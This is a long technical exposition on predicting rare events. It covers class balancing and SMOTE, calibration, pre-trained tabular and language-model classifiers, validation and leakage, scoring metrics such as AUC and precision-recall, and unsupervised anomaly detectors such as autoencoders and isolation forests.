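Researchers can balance the training data in several ways. Suppose a dataset has 100 events and 9,900 non-events. Random undersampling keeps all the events and a random 100 of the non-events, so the model learns from 200 cases. Random oversampling draws events repeatedly until there are 9,900, so each appears 99 times on average. Class weighting leaves the data unchanged but counts an error on an event 99 times as heavily as an error on a non-event. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a review, describes a suicide model with weights of 124/125 for people who died by suicide and 1/125 for everyone else.

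The best-known method is SMOTE, short for synthetic minority over-sampling technique, which invents new events instead of copying old ones. It takes a real event, finds the five other events most similar to it, picks one of them at random, and places a new event somewhere on the straight line between the two:

new case = first event + λ × (second event − first event)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose one failed company had debts of 80% of its assets and a loss of 4%, and a similar one had debts of 100% and a loss of 12%. If λ is 0.25, the synthetic failure has debts of 85% and a loss of 6%. The method assumes that companies between two failures would also fail. If many healthy companies have debts of 85% and losses of 6%, the model learns from a false example.

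SMOTE dates from 2002. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) report in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* that more than 34,000 works had cited it by November 2026, half of them outside computer science. They audited 76 papers, about half of which proposed SMOTE variants. In the papers that introduced them, new methods beat SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner, but independent studies found that such gains shrink with strong classifiers and well-chosen thresholds. They also estimated, from a random sample of 300 applications, that 37% balance the whole dataset before splitting off the test cases. Synthetic events built partly from test cases can then end up in the training data, which makes the results look too good. Intharah and colleagues accept that oversampling helps in some settings, but argue that for tabular data a new variant should no longer count as a contribution unless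 it beats class weights and a tuned threshold.

### What balancing does to the probabilities

Without King and Zeng's correction, training on a sample of half events and half non-events multiplies the predicted odds for every case by (1 − τ)/τ, where τ is the true base rate. At a base rate of 1%, the factor is 99.

| True probability | Probability after training on a half-and-half sample |
|---|---|
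| 0.2% | 16.6% |
| 1% | 50.0% |
| 5% | 83.9% |
| 10% | 91.7% |

After balancing, an average case appears as likely as not to be an event. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, found almost exactly this in simulations with 2,500 or 5,000 cases and 3 to 24 variables. They compared undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE with leaving the data unchanged, using ordinary and ridge logits. Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount by which z must change for the average prediction to be right. The factor above implies an intercept of −4.6 at a base rate of 1%, −2.2 at 10% and −0.85 at 30%. The median intercepts after balancing were no higher than −4.5, −2.1 and −0.7 respectively, while those without balancing were close to zero.

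Balancing did not improve the ranking. The median AUC of the logits trained on the original data was never below that of the balanced ones, and undersampling often reduced it. In a real dataset of 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant, all versions had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.80. With a threshold of 50%, the model trained on the original data detected about 30% of the malignant tumours. Either balancing the data or lowering the threshold to the base rate raised this to between 69% and 75%. By the study's measure of benefit, doctors who took the balanced models' probabilities at face value and treated patients above a threshold of 30% would have done more harm than if they had treated nobody.

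All of these models were logits. Carriero and colleagues extended the test to support vector machines, random forests, XGBoost and two methods with undersampling built in. They simulated 2,000 datasets for each of 18 combinations of base rate, sample size and number of variables. Models trained on the original data were on average at least as well calibrated as those trained on balanced data, and balancing nearly always inflated the predicted risks. At a base rate of 2%, the logit's mean squared error was 0.02 without balancing and between 0.15 and 0.19 with it. A model that gave everyone a risk of zero would also score 0.02, so this measure can detect inflated probabilities but can hardly identify a good model. Even without balancing, calibration at this base rate varied widely from one sample to the next, as expected with around 36 events. The simulated variables followed bell curves, so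 the data had no sharp thresholds that tree-based models could use.

*Tipping the Balance* found similar results on real data. It retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with base rates from about 2% to 35%. Oversampling lowered AUC by 0.002, undersampling by 0.004 and SMOTE by 0.01, while the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities rose by 0.03 to 0.08.

Recalibration can repair much of the damage. Carriero and colleagues found that it often wasn't enough, but they adjusted only the intercept, which doesn't correct predictions that are too spread out. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* used methods that can also change the spread, and these cut the calibration error of forests and boosted trees by up to 66% while lowering AUC by 0.002. The paper's worst case was undersampling with 70 non-events per event, where the average gap between predicted and observed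 frequencies rose from 0.8 to 39.5 percentage points. The paper attributes this largely to small training sets, but the change in base rate must explain much of it, since correcting for that change repaired undersampling in the same paper. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* also found that correcting for the changed base rate generally improved both logits and tree-based models trained on balanced data.

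### Where balancing may still help

A bank that can investigate only 500 transactions a day needs to find the 500 most suspicious ones, and their exact probabilities do not matter. For such uses, balancing is worthwhile only if it improves the ranking, and whether it does depends on the classifier. In Carriero and colleagues' simulations with a base rate of 2%, every form of balancing raised the AUC of support vector machines and random forests, lowered that of XGBoost, and did not improve that of logit. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* reports that SMOTE raised the calibration error of forests and boosted trees by only about 0.9 percentage points, and judges that the gains in ranking typically outweigh this increase.

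Balancing also makes sense when software flags every case with a predicted probability above 50% and the user can't change that threshold. A model trained on equal numbers of events and non-events predicts more than 50% whenever a case's true probability exceeds the base rate, so balancing has the same effect as lowering the threshold to the base rate.

### Models trained in advance on other tables

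Some newer classifiers are trained on other data before the user applies them. TabPFN, for example, is a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables, each generated by a randomly chosen mechanism linking the variables to the outcome. For each table, the network received some rows with their outcomes and had to predict the outcomes of other rows. A user then gives it a table of past cases and a new case, and it returns a probability in one step, without fitting a model to that table. In principle this suits rare events, because the user's few events only have to indicate which of the patterns learned in training applies.

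*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) tested this by gradually removing defaulters from six loan datasets until defaults fell from 15% of cases to 0.25%. The table shows average AUCs. TabICLv2 is another pre-trained model.

| Classifier | 15% defaults | 0.25% defaults |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.783 | 0.718 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.778 | 0.715 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.770 | 0.683 |
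| Logit | 0.716 | 0.689 |

CatBoost lost its clear lead over the logit, as the argument about flexibility and events would predict, while the pre-trained models kept theirs. The logit's 0.006 lead over CatBoost at the lowest rate is too small to count as a win. The smallest dataset would have had only about 60 defaulters left at that rate, and CatBoost ran with its default settings, which a careful user would tune. Randomly removing defaulters also doesn't reproduce a loan portfolio in which defaults are naturally rare.

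The pre-trained models' probabilities require more caution than their rankings. On the full versions of 14 loan datasets, TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate in every one, by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The logit's average error was under 0.1 percentage points, and CatBoost tended to predict too many defaults. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* found that TabPFN was well calibrated on balanced data, but its predictions became more biased towards the more common outcome as imbalance grew.

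*V4FinBench* (2026) is a larger test that used naturally rare events. It contains 1.1 million yearly records of companies in Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, with 131 variables. Between 0.19% and 0.36% of records count as severe distress, which means negative equity, an operating loss and too little cash or other short-term assets, all in the company's last report. *V4FinBench* used a logit with a ridge penalty and set thresholds on separate validation data to balance precision against sensitivity.

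| Classifier | AUC, 1 year ahead | Sensitivity | Precision | AUC, 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with ridge penalty | 0.903 | 16% | 7% | 0.826 |
| Random forest | 0.918 | 23% | 10% | 0.848 |
| XGBoost | 0.941 | 25% | 14% | 0.878 |
| TabPFN, random context | 0.911 | 22% | 8% | 0.834 |
| TabPFN, balanced context | 0.944 | 25% | 13% | 0.888 |

The sensitivity and precision columns are for predictions one year ahead. At that horizon, XGBoost found 50% more distressed companies than the logit, with twice the precision, although six in seven of its alarms were still false. The training data held roughly 1,800 cases of distress, or 14 per variable. Van der Ploeg and colleagues found flexible methods still unreliable at 200 events per variable, but they did not test boosting. Boosting can evidently make good use of events numbering in the thousands, even at a base rate of 0.3%.

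TabPFN's result depended on balancing the sample. The version tested could use only 10,000 past records at a time, and a random 10,000 contain about 30 distressed companies. The researchers gave it most of the distressed companies and about three times as many healthy ones, chosen to represent different types of company. They also trained it further on such samples. Simply undersampling the healthy companies at random produced most of the improvement, with an AUC of 0.938 one year ahead. Undersampling helps when a model can use only a limited number of records, because leaving out non-events makes room for more events.

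### Language models that reason about each case

Language models can also classify cases, and they can use case notes that a table leaves out. *V4FinBench* converted its company records into text and trained Llama-3-8B, a small language model released in 2024, to answer yes or no to whether a company would become distressed. It trained XGBoost on the same 16,000 records, about 50 of which were cases of distress in the one-year task. One year ahead, the language model's AUC was 0.568, little better than chance, while XGBoost's was 0.937. This is weak evidence about much larger models, but it shows that a language model does not necessarily forecast well from accounting figures.

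In *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) used text that suits language models better, such as hospital notes and consumer complaints. In their method, LPCORP, a small language model first reasons about a case and predicts the outcome. A logit or a simple neural network then uses the original text and the reasoning to estimate whether the prediction is correct, and reverses it if not. They argue that checking predictions is easier than predicting the outcome because right and wrong predictions are more evenly balanced than events and non-events.

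They describe rare events as those with a base rate of 1% to 15%, but two of their three datasets have rates of 21% and 22%, which Shyalika and colleagues would place in the most common of their four levels. The third dataset covers cardiac arrest in hospital, with 205 cases in 8,931 admissions (2.3%). On its test data, correction left sensitivity at 42.5% and raised precision from 3.7% to 4.4%. Among 1,787 patients, this removed about 70 false alarms and left roughly 370, alongside 17 correct warnings. The correction threshold was the one that did best on the test data. The study also had no comparison with an ordinary classifier trained directly on the notes, so the benefit of the language model's reasoning is unknown.

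The paper's claim of cost savings above 40% comes from hospital readmissions, one of the two common outcomes. For cardiac arrest, the estimated saving rose from 19.5% to 23.2%. These estimates assume that acting on a correct warning always prevents the arrest and that each intervention costs 2% as much as an arrest. If the intervention worked only half the time, the saving would be about 2% by the paper's formula.

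## Testing a rare-event forecast on data the model has not seen

Bulgakov and Turchin chose their correction threshold on the same patients they used to measure its benefit, so their small gain in precision may be partly luck. Testing any model on data used to build it has this problem, and a shortage of events makes it worse. Suppose a researcher has records of ten wars and 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no variables, each true in half of all cases. Each variable has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being true in all ten wars, so about one of the 1,000 will be true in all ten and look like a precondition for war. A flexible classifier also searches through combinations of variables and finds many more such coincidences. Its error rate on its own training data is therefore almost no guide to its error rate on new cases. In small samples, the training error rate is usually zero, as Varma and Simon (2006) point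 out in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*.

### Holding data back

The simplest out-of-sample test sets aside a random part of the data, fits the model on the rest, and scores it once on the part set aside. Memorising the training cases does not improve this score. With 30 events and 30% of the data held out, the test set contains nine events on average, but a random draw can easily give five or thirteen. Researchers therefore often stratify, which means splitting events and non-events separately so that both parts have the same base rate. The test data no longer count as unseen once the researcher changes the model in response to the result. Varma and Simon criticise the paper that introduced one gene-expression classifier because a setting was chosen partly by its error on the test data, which made those data part of the training.

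K-fold cross-validation makes fuller use of scarce events. The researcher divides the data into k parts, or folds, usually five or ten, fits the model on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each fold has been left out once. All 30 events then count in the test, and the result no longer depends on a single split. But ten folds have only three events each on average, and without stratification about one fold in 25 would have none, so its AUC could not be calculated. The variation between folds is also a poor guide to the uncertainty of the result. *Validating the validation*, a reanalysis of drug-discovery models, cites earlier simulations in which this variation considerably understated the true error.

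Some researchers with very small datasets test a model on one case at a time, after training it on all the others. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, showed that this distorts AUC. If 10 of 1,000 cases are events, leaving out an event lowers the base rate of the training data to 9 in 999, while leaving out a non-event raises it slightly, to 10 in 999. A model that only predicts the base rate of its training data therefore scores every event below every non-event, so its AUC is 0 instead of 0.5. On random data, a ridge-penalized logit had an average AUC of 0.23.

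Austin and colleagues propose removing from each training set one random case whose outcome is opposite to that of the held-out case, which keeps the base rate constant. This raised the median AUC on 49 public datasets from 0.74 to 0.81, but the gains were only about 0.02 or less for four published medical models. Unlike most testing errors, letting the base rate vary makes models look worse than they are. It can also favour weak penalties over strong ones, which is unhelpful when events are few.

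Clusters of related cases can make a model look more accurate than it is. If the training data include Iraq in 1985 and a test fold includes Iraq in 1986, a flexible model can do well just by fitting patterns specific to Iraq. To test how it would perform in a new country, researchers have to keep all of each country's years in the same fold. Data on firms need the same grouping. Clustered data also contain less evidence than the number of event-years suggests, because a ten-year war supplies ten event-years but is closer to one event.

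Most classifiers also have settings to choose, such as the depth of the trees or the strength of a penalty. Trying many settings and reporting the best cross-validated score tends to make a classifier look more accurate than it is. Varma and Simon tested this on datasets of 40 cases, half in each class, with 6,000 random variables unrelated to the class. The true error rate was 50%, but after tuning, the cross-validated estimate was below 30% in 18.5% of datasets for one classifier and in 38% for support vector machines.

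Nested cross-validation prevents this by separating tuning from scoring. With five outer folds, the researcher sets one aside, runs a separate cross-validation within the other four to choose the settings, refits the model on all four, and scores it on the fold set aside. The researcher then repeats these steps for each of the other outer folds. Varma and Simon found that this gave almost unbiased estimates. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* reports that on random data, both nested cross-validation and a single held-out sample gave results at chance level, regardless of sample size.

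Nested cross-validation leaves even fewer events in each fold. With 30 events, each outer training set has 24 and each of five inner folds has about five, so the choice of settings depends largely on luck. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues that the unnested version, which takes less computation, is usually good enough for choosing a classifier, but accepts that the winner's score is too optimistic. That optimism matters when comparing machine learning with regression, because a study that tries ten machine-learning classifiers against one logit gives machine learning ten chances to score well by luck. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* warns against reporting only the best of many results.

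In their usual random form, all these designs let a model use data from 2005 to predict 1995, which no forecaster can do. Testing in time order prevents this: the researcher fits the model on data up to 1990 and forecasts 1991, then adds 1991 to the training data and forecasts 1992, and so on. The training data must also stop early enough that every outcome is known. At the end of 1990, a model that predicts war within two years can learn only from cases dated 1988 or earlier, because nobody knows yet whether a country at peace at the end of 1989 will stay at peace through 1991.

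The most realistic way to test a forecasting model is to train it on data up to a cut-off date, test it on later data, and repeat with later cut-offs. However, this design makes the least use of the available events, because the earliest forecasts rest on very few past events and only events after the first cut-off count in the test. If 12 of the 15 banking crises in the test period began in 2008, the test mainly shows whether the model would have predicted one global crisis. Random cross-validation folds may still suit other tasks, such as finding undetected frauds in old records.

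### How leakage happens

Leakage is information that reaches the model in a test but would not be available when forecasting. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes it as a spurious relationship between the variables and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. Leakage usually makes a model look better than it is. By May 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's Princeton University website of the same name listed 648 affected papers in 30 fields.

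Information from the test data often leaks into the model when researchers prepare the data before splitting them. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 irrelevant variables, picks the one that is true in all ten wars, and only then sets aside three wars for testing. The variable will "predict" those three perfectly. Filling in missing values from the whole dataset or oversampling before the split can also leak information. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, generated 10,000 cases with five random variables and labelled a random 10% of them as events. Oversampling with SMOTE before the split gave an AUC of 0.95 on the test data, while using it after the split gave 0.48.

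Vandewiele and colleagues then reproduced 11 studies that had predicted premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus, using a public dataset of 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended early. Seven of the studies had reported AUCs between 0.89 and 0.99, which Vandewiele and colleagues could approach only by oversampling before the split. When they oversampled after the split, the AUCs of the seven methods fell to between 0.47 and 0.62. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) reached the same conclusion about one of the 11 studies by arithmetic alone, showing that no proper five-fold cross-validation of the original data could have produced its combination of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity (the share of non-events left unflagged).

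A test can also overstate a model's accuracy if the model uses variables recorded after the event. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure. The same mistake can be hard to see when figures are published after the period they cover. A company's accounts for 2019 may not appear until mid-2020, so a model that uses them to predict a failure in January 2020 relies on figures that nobody outside the company had at the time. Software can't easily detect this, because whether a variable is legitimate depends on what the forecaster would know on the day of the forecast.

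Near-duplicate cases on both sides of the split also leak information. If a researcher cuts one patient's recording into ten segments and puts seven in the training data and three in the test data, a model can score well by recognising the patient. The two years of Iraq in the earlier example are near-duplicates too. Whether this counts as leakage depends on what the researcher claims the model can do. A bank that wants to predict fraud among its existing customers may test on customers the model has seen before, as long as the test transactions come later, but the result doesn't show that the model works on new customers.

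The test data should also contain events at their real base rate, because precision depends on it. A classifier that flags 80% of events and 5% of non-events has a precision of 94% on a test set that is half events, but only 14% at a base rate of 1%.

### What each score measures

*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) simulates two classifiers that make the differences between scores easy to see. Classifier A gives most non-events low scores and spreads the events' scores evenly over the whole range. Classifier B gives most events high scores and spreads the non-events' scores evenly. The table applies their score distributions to 10,000 cases, including 100 events. A and B each flag their 100 highest-scoring cases, and the two constant forecasts flag none.

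| Forecast | Accuracy | AUC | Events in top 100 | Area under precision-recall curve | Brier score | Average predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for every case ("never") | 99.0% | 0.50 | 1 (by chance) | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0% |
| 1% for every case | 99.0% | 0.50 | 1 (by chance) | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 1% |
| A, calibrated | 98.6% | 0.80 | 29 | 0.26 | 0.0084 | 1% |
| B, calibrated | 98.1% | 0.80 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.0098 | 1% |
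| A, trained on balanced data and uncorrected | 98.6% | 0.80 | 29 | 0.26 | 0.1497 | 36% |

"Never" has the best accuracy, as it did against Finley's tornado forecasts, because A raises more than two false alarms for each of its 29 hits. A and B have the same AUC because each ranks a random event above a random non-event 80% of the time. But B spreads 9,900 non-events evenly over its range, so even the top hundredth of that range contains about 99 of them, which far outnumber the events there. An investigator with time to check 100 cases would find 29 events with A and four with B.

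A precision-recall curve shows this difference. It plots precision against sensitivity, called recall in machine learning, as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. The area under the curve is roughly the average precision over all levels of sensitivity. A random ranking has an area equal to the base rate, here 0.01, so A's area of 0.26 is about 26 times that of a random ranking.

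The Brier score evaluates the probabilities themselves. It is the mean squared error that Carriero and colleagues reported, the average of

(predicted probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for an event and 0 for a non-event, so lower is better. An event to which the model gave 10% adds 0.81 to the total, and a non-event with the same forecast adds 0.01. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Because good and useless forecasts of rare events differ only in the third or fourth decimal place, it helps to compare each score with that of the constant 1% forecast: A's score is 15% lower and B's 1% lower.

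Ranking scores do not show that balancing has inflated the probabilities. In the last row of the table, A's AUC and precision are unchanged, but its Brier score is almost 15 times that of "never". To check calibration, researchers group cases by predicted probability and count the events in each group. About 5% of the cases with a forecast near 5% should be events. A useful forecast must also distinguish between cases. The constant 1% forecast passes the calibration check perfectly but gives every case the same probability. The check is also weak when there are few events. If a model gives 40 cases a probability of 10%, anything from one to eight events would be unsurprising.

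### The dispute over AUC and precision-recall

Saito and Rehmsmeier concluded that precision-recall curves are more informative than AUC when events are rare. They tested five programs for finding a type of gene in a worm's genome, with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. RNAmicro had the best AUC, 0.886, but the area under its precision-recall curve was only 0.054. MiRFinder had the largest precision-recall area, 0.106, with an AUC of 0.772. Saito and Rehmsmeier also reviewed 33 published studies that used imbalanced data. Of these, 22 reported AUC or the ROC curve, and only four used precision-recall curves.

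Since then, many researchers have turned this into a rule that rare events call for precision-recall. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 424 papers that state it, 167 of them without citing any source, and argue that the rule is wrong. They start from two formulas. If f is the share of non-events that score above a given event, q the share of all cases that do, and b the base rate, then, averaging over all events,

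AUC = 1 − average of f

area under precision-recall curve = 1 − (1 − b) × average of (f / q)

AUC and average precision count the same mistakes but weight them differently. Average precision divides by q, which is tiny near the top of the ranking, so mistakes there count for far more. Suppose there are 100 events and the highest-ranked one is in second place, below a non-event. Swapping the two raises average precision by 0.005. Moving the 90th event from place 5,000 to 4,999 raises it by less than a hundred-thousandth as much. AUC rises by the same amount in both cases. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on which mistakes matter to the user, not on how rare the events are.

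Classifiers A and B support this. A is far better for someone who can check only 100 cases, but finding 90 of the 100 events would mean checking about 6,600 cases with A and about 4,400 with B. Precision-recall favours A, which would be the wrong choice for a screening programme where a missed case is fatal. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC for such screening and for general comparisons where nobody knows how serious each kind of error is. They recommend precision-recall when false alarms are expensive and users act only on the top cases, as when chemists choose a few molecules for costly tests.

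They also warn that choosing models by the area under the precision-recall curve can favour groups with a higher base rate. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, repeatedly choosing the model with the larger area improved the ranking within the 5% group. In the more realistic version of the simulation, it also worsened the ranking within the 1% group. The effect was mild on real data and appeared mainly where the groups' base rates differed most.

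Another advantage of AUC for comparing studies is that it stays the same when only the base rate changes. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) defend it as robust for that reason in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. Precision changes with the base rate, so a reader needs both base rates to tell whether a precision-recall area of 0.3 in one country's data is better than 0.2 in another's.

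For most fraud and crisis forecasting, the area under the precision-recall curve is more useful than the area under the ROC curve, because someone has to investigate the alarms. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which tests a classifier on card transactions with a fraud rate of 0.17%, follows Saito and Rehmsmeier in preferring precision-recall because fraud is rare, but investigators' limited time would be a better reason. Neither area shows how many events a model can catch within a fixed limit on false alarms. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) therefore rejects both and measures the sensitivity a model can reach while keeping the share of false alarms below a cap. Researchers on banking crises use a score called relative usefulness, which weighs misses against false alarms.

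### How uncertain a score is with few test events

All these scores are estimates, and their precision depends mostly on the number of events in the test data. If a model catches seven of ten events, its measured sensitivity is 70%, but the 95% Wilson interval for its true sensitivity runs from about 40% to 89%. If it catches 70 of 100, the interval is 60% to 78%. The false-alarm rate is much more certain because non-events are plentiful. If the model flags 100 of 10,000 non-events, the interval is 0.8% to 1.2%.

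AUC has the same weakness, even when the test includes thousands of non-events. With ten test events, the standard error of A's AUC of 0.80 is about 0.08, so a different ten events could easily give 0.70 or 0.90. In many published comparisons between machine learning and logit, the conclusion depends on a smaller difference than that.

Testing both models on the same events makes the comparison fairer, because a hard set of events lowers both scores. But suppose a random forest catches nine of ten events, including all seven that a logit catches, so the models disagree on only two. If they were equally good, both disagreements would favour the same model half the time, so the result is little evidence that the forest is better. This calculation assumes that the events are independent. If they were bank failures in a single panic, the uncertainty would be larger.

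### Judging forecasts only after disasters

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses two cases to show what goes wrong when people examine forecasts only after a disaster. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated economists who had predicted it. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though the country's supreme court later acquitted the scientists.

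In a simulation of 10,000 outcomes with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a third of the variance was predictable. One forecaster knew the predictable part and used it perfectly. A second, the "extremist", had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast.

| Forecast | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect use of the predictable part | 0.64 | 1.35 |
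| 0 every time | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist's forecasts are by far the worst overall but the best for the extreme outcomes. Similarly, for a yes-or-no event, a forecaster who predicts war with certainty for every country in every year has a sensitivity of 100% and, on the wars alone, a perfect Brier score. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect scrutiny only after a crisis have reason to exaggerate the danger, since nobody will examine their false warnings.

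The problem is worst where outcomes are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made most of the variation predictable, the honest forecast scored best even among the extreme outcomes. Wars and financial crises are much less predictable, so it is safest to score every forecast, including those for years without such events. Researchers can group cases by forecast probability, for example by checking all those above 20%, but should not group them by outcome.

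Those who care most about extremes can use weighted scoring rules, which give extra weight to extreme outcomes while still rewarding honest probabilities. In the simulation, these rules restored the perfect forecast to first place. But they were generally no better than ordinary scoring rules at identifying the better of two forecasts, and for the most extreme outcomes they were sometimes much worse.

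## Anomaly detection: methods and benchmark experiments

A bank that knows of three frauds cannot train a classifier on them, but it may have records of millions of ordinary transactions. An anomaly detector can learn from those records instead. It scores each new case by how poorly the case fits the records, and flags the cases with the highest scores. The score is not a probability, because the detector has no information about how often events occur. Users therefore tend to set the threshold for flagging by the number of cases they have time to check.

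Unsupervised detectors learn without labels from all the records, which usually include a few events. One-class detectors learn only from cases confirmed to be ordinary. Weakly supervised detectors learn from unlabelled records plus a few known events. Papers use the term "semi-supervised" differently. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) uses it for training on ordinary cases alone, while *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) mostly uses it for training with a few labelled events.

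### Four ways to measure how unusual a case is

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each case into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original from them. Training adjusts the network until it reconstructs the training cases as accurately as it can. For a case with d variables, the error is

error = (1/d) × [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (x_d − x̂_d)²]

where x₁ is the true value of the first variable and x̂₁ the reconstructed one. If companies' tax bills normally follow their profits, the network can store one number for both, and it will then get a company with large profits and no tax wrong. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) gives an example with pictures. Its network squeezes the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit into 64 numbers. After training on 60,000 digits, it has to reconstruct 10,000 new ones and a picture of a shoe, and the shoe should produce an unusually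 large error. Hain and Jurowetzki apply the same method to breakthrough patents.

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a case from the rest. As *RIFT* (2026) describes the algorithm, each tree starts from a random sample of cases, picks a variable at random, and cuts the sample at a random point between that variable's lowest and highest values. It then cuts each part in the same way until every case is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth. Unusual cases tend to end up alone after only a few cuts. The forest averages the number of cuts over many trees and turns it into a score:

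score = 2^(−average number of cuts / c(n))

Here n is the number of cases in the sample, and c(n) is a benchmark for the average number of cuts in a random tree of that size. *Enhancing Claim Classification with Feature Extraction from Anomaly-Detection-Derived Routine and Peculiarity Profiles* (2022), a study of insurance claims, gives the formula:

c(n) = 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) − 2(n − 1)/n

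A case that needs exactly c(n) cuts scores 0.5, and cases that need fewer score higher.

Suppose five companies have debts of 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 170% of their assets. The first cut can fall anywhere between 40 and 170, so it has a 77% chance (100 in 130) of landing between 70 and 170 and isolating the most indebted company at once. The company at 60% always needs at least two cuts, one on each side. With c(5) = 2.57, the averages over all possible trees are:

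| Debt, % of assets | Average cuts until alone | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 3.33 | 0.41 |
| 60 | 3.41 | 0.40 |
| 70 | 2.83 | 0.47 |
| 170 | 1.25 | 0.71 |

Each cut uses only one variable. *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (2022) points out that this makes it hard to isolate cases that are unusual only in a complicated combination of variables. The company with large profits and no tax may go undetected if many companies have large profits and many others pay no tax.

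Another simple detector scores each case by its distance to, say, its fifth-nearest neighbour. This works badly when some groups of cases lie closer together than others. Suppose a utility's debt ratio typically differs from those of its nearest neighbours by one percentage point, and a start-up's by ten. A utility ten points away from all other utilities then gets the same score as an ordinary start-up.

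The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing densities. In slightly simplified form, the method finds a case's nearest neighbours and takes its density as one divided by its average distance to them. It then does the same for each neighbour and divides the neighbours' average density by the case's own. The ordinary start-up gets (1/10) / (1/10) = 1, and the stray utility gets (1/1) / (1/10) = 10. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues introduced the method in *LOF* (2000), where they argued that being an outlier is often better treated as a matter of degree than as a yes-or-no question.

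A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the bulk of the training cases. It uses a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. To score a new case, it adds up the case's similarities to the training cases on or outside the boundary, multiplying each by a learned weight. If the sum is below a cut-off, the new case lies outside the boundary. The user sets in advance the maximum share of training cases that may fall outside, for example 1%, and how fast similarity fades with distance. If it fades too fast, the boundary shrinks to small regions around individual training cases, and if it fades too slowly, the boundary takes in the empty space between separate groups.

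A researcher needs enough labelled events to choose such settings by cross-validation, because the settings are scored against the labels. In *From Zero to Hero*, Ding, Wen and colleagues (2026) consider the lack of labels for this purpose a fundamental obstacle to using detectors in practice.

### Unusual cases that an autoencoder misses

Bouman and Heskes argue that an autoencoder does not always reconstruct unusual cases badly. Suppose that every ordinary case has two equal variables, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2). The network can store each case as one number and reconstruct it by repeating that number, but it will then also reconstruct (1,000, 1,000) perfectly, although that case is far from the data. Bouman and Heskes prove that every fully trained linear autoencoder perfectly reconstructs some cases at any distance from the training cases. Most modern networks are not linear, but many use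 units that behave linearly outside the range of the data, and in experiments these networks also reconstructed some distant cases well.

They also trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s and searched for images that it would wrongly accept. One image that resembled none of the three digits had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any real training digit was 8.47. A network trained on 0s and 1s reconstructed a blend of the two with an error of 0.022, while the real digits had errors of at least 1.61.

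Bouman and Heskes constructed these images deliberately, so the experiment shows that an autoencoder can miss a glaring anomaly but doesn't measure how often it would miss a real one. The problem appeared in only some networks, depending on the digits chosen and the random numbers from which training started, and a user without labelled events cannot tell whether a particular network has it. Such blind spots matter most in fraud detection and computer security, where an opponent has a motive to search for them. Unsupervised training makes misses more likely, since the network may also learn to reconstruct unlabelled events in its training data.

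### When rare does not mean unusual

Liu (2017), in *Anomaly detection using isolation*, describes anomalies as "few in number and different from other normal data". Rare events are few by definition, but they need not be different. Bayes' theorem shows how much depends on this. For a case whose variables have the values x,

probability of an event = b × g(x) / p(x)

where b is the base rate, g(x) is how common those values are among events, and p(x) is how common they are among all cases. An unsupervised detector in effect estimates only p(x) and flags the cases for which it is low. That ranks cases correctly if events are equally common at all values of x, and roughly correctly if g(x) varies much less than p(x). If events mostly have the same values as ordinary cases, the ranking may be no better than chance, or even worse. A classifier estimates the whole ratio, which is why it needs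 examples of events. In forecasting, the variables also have to look unusual before the event happens.

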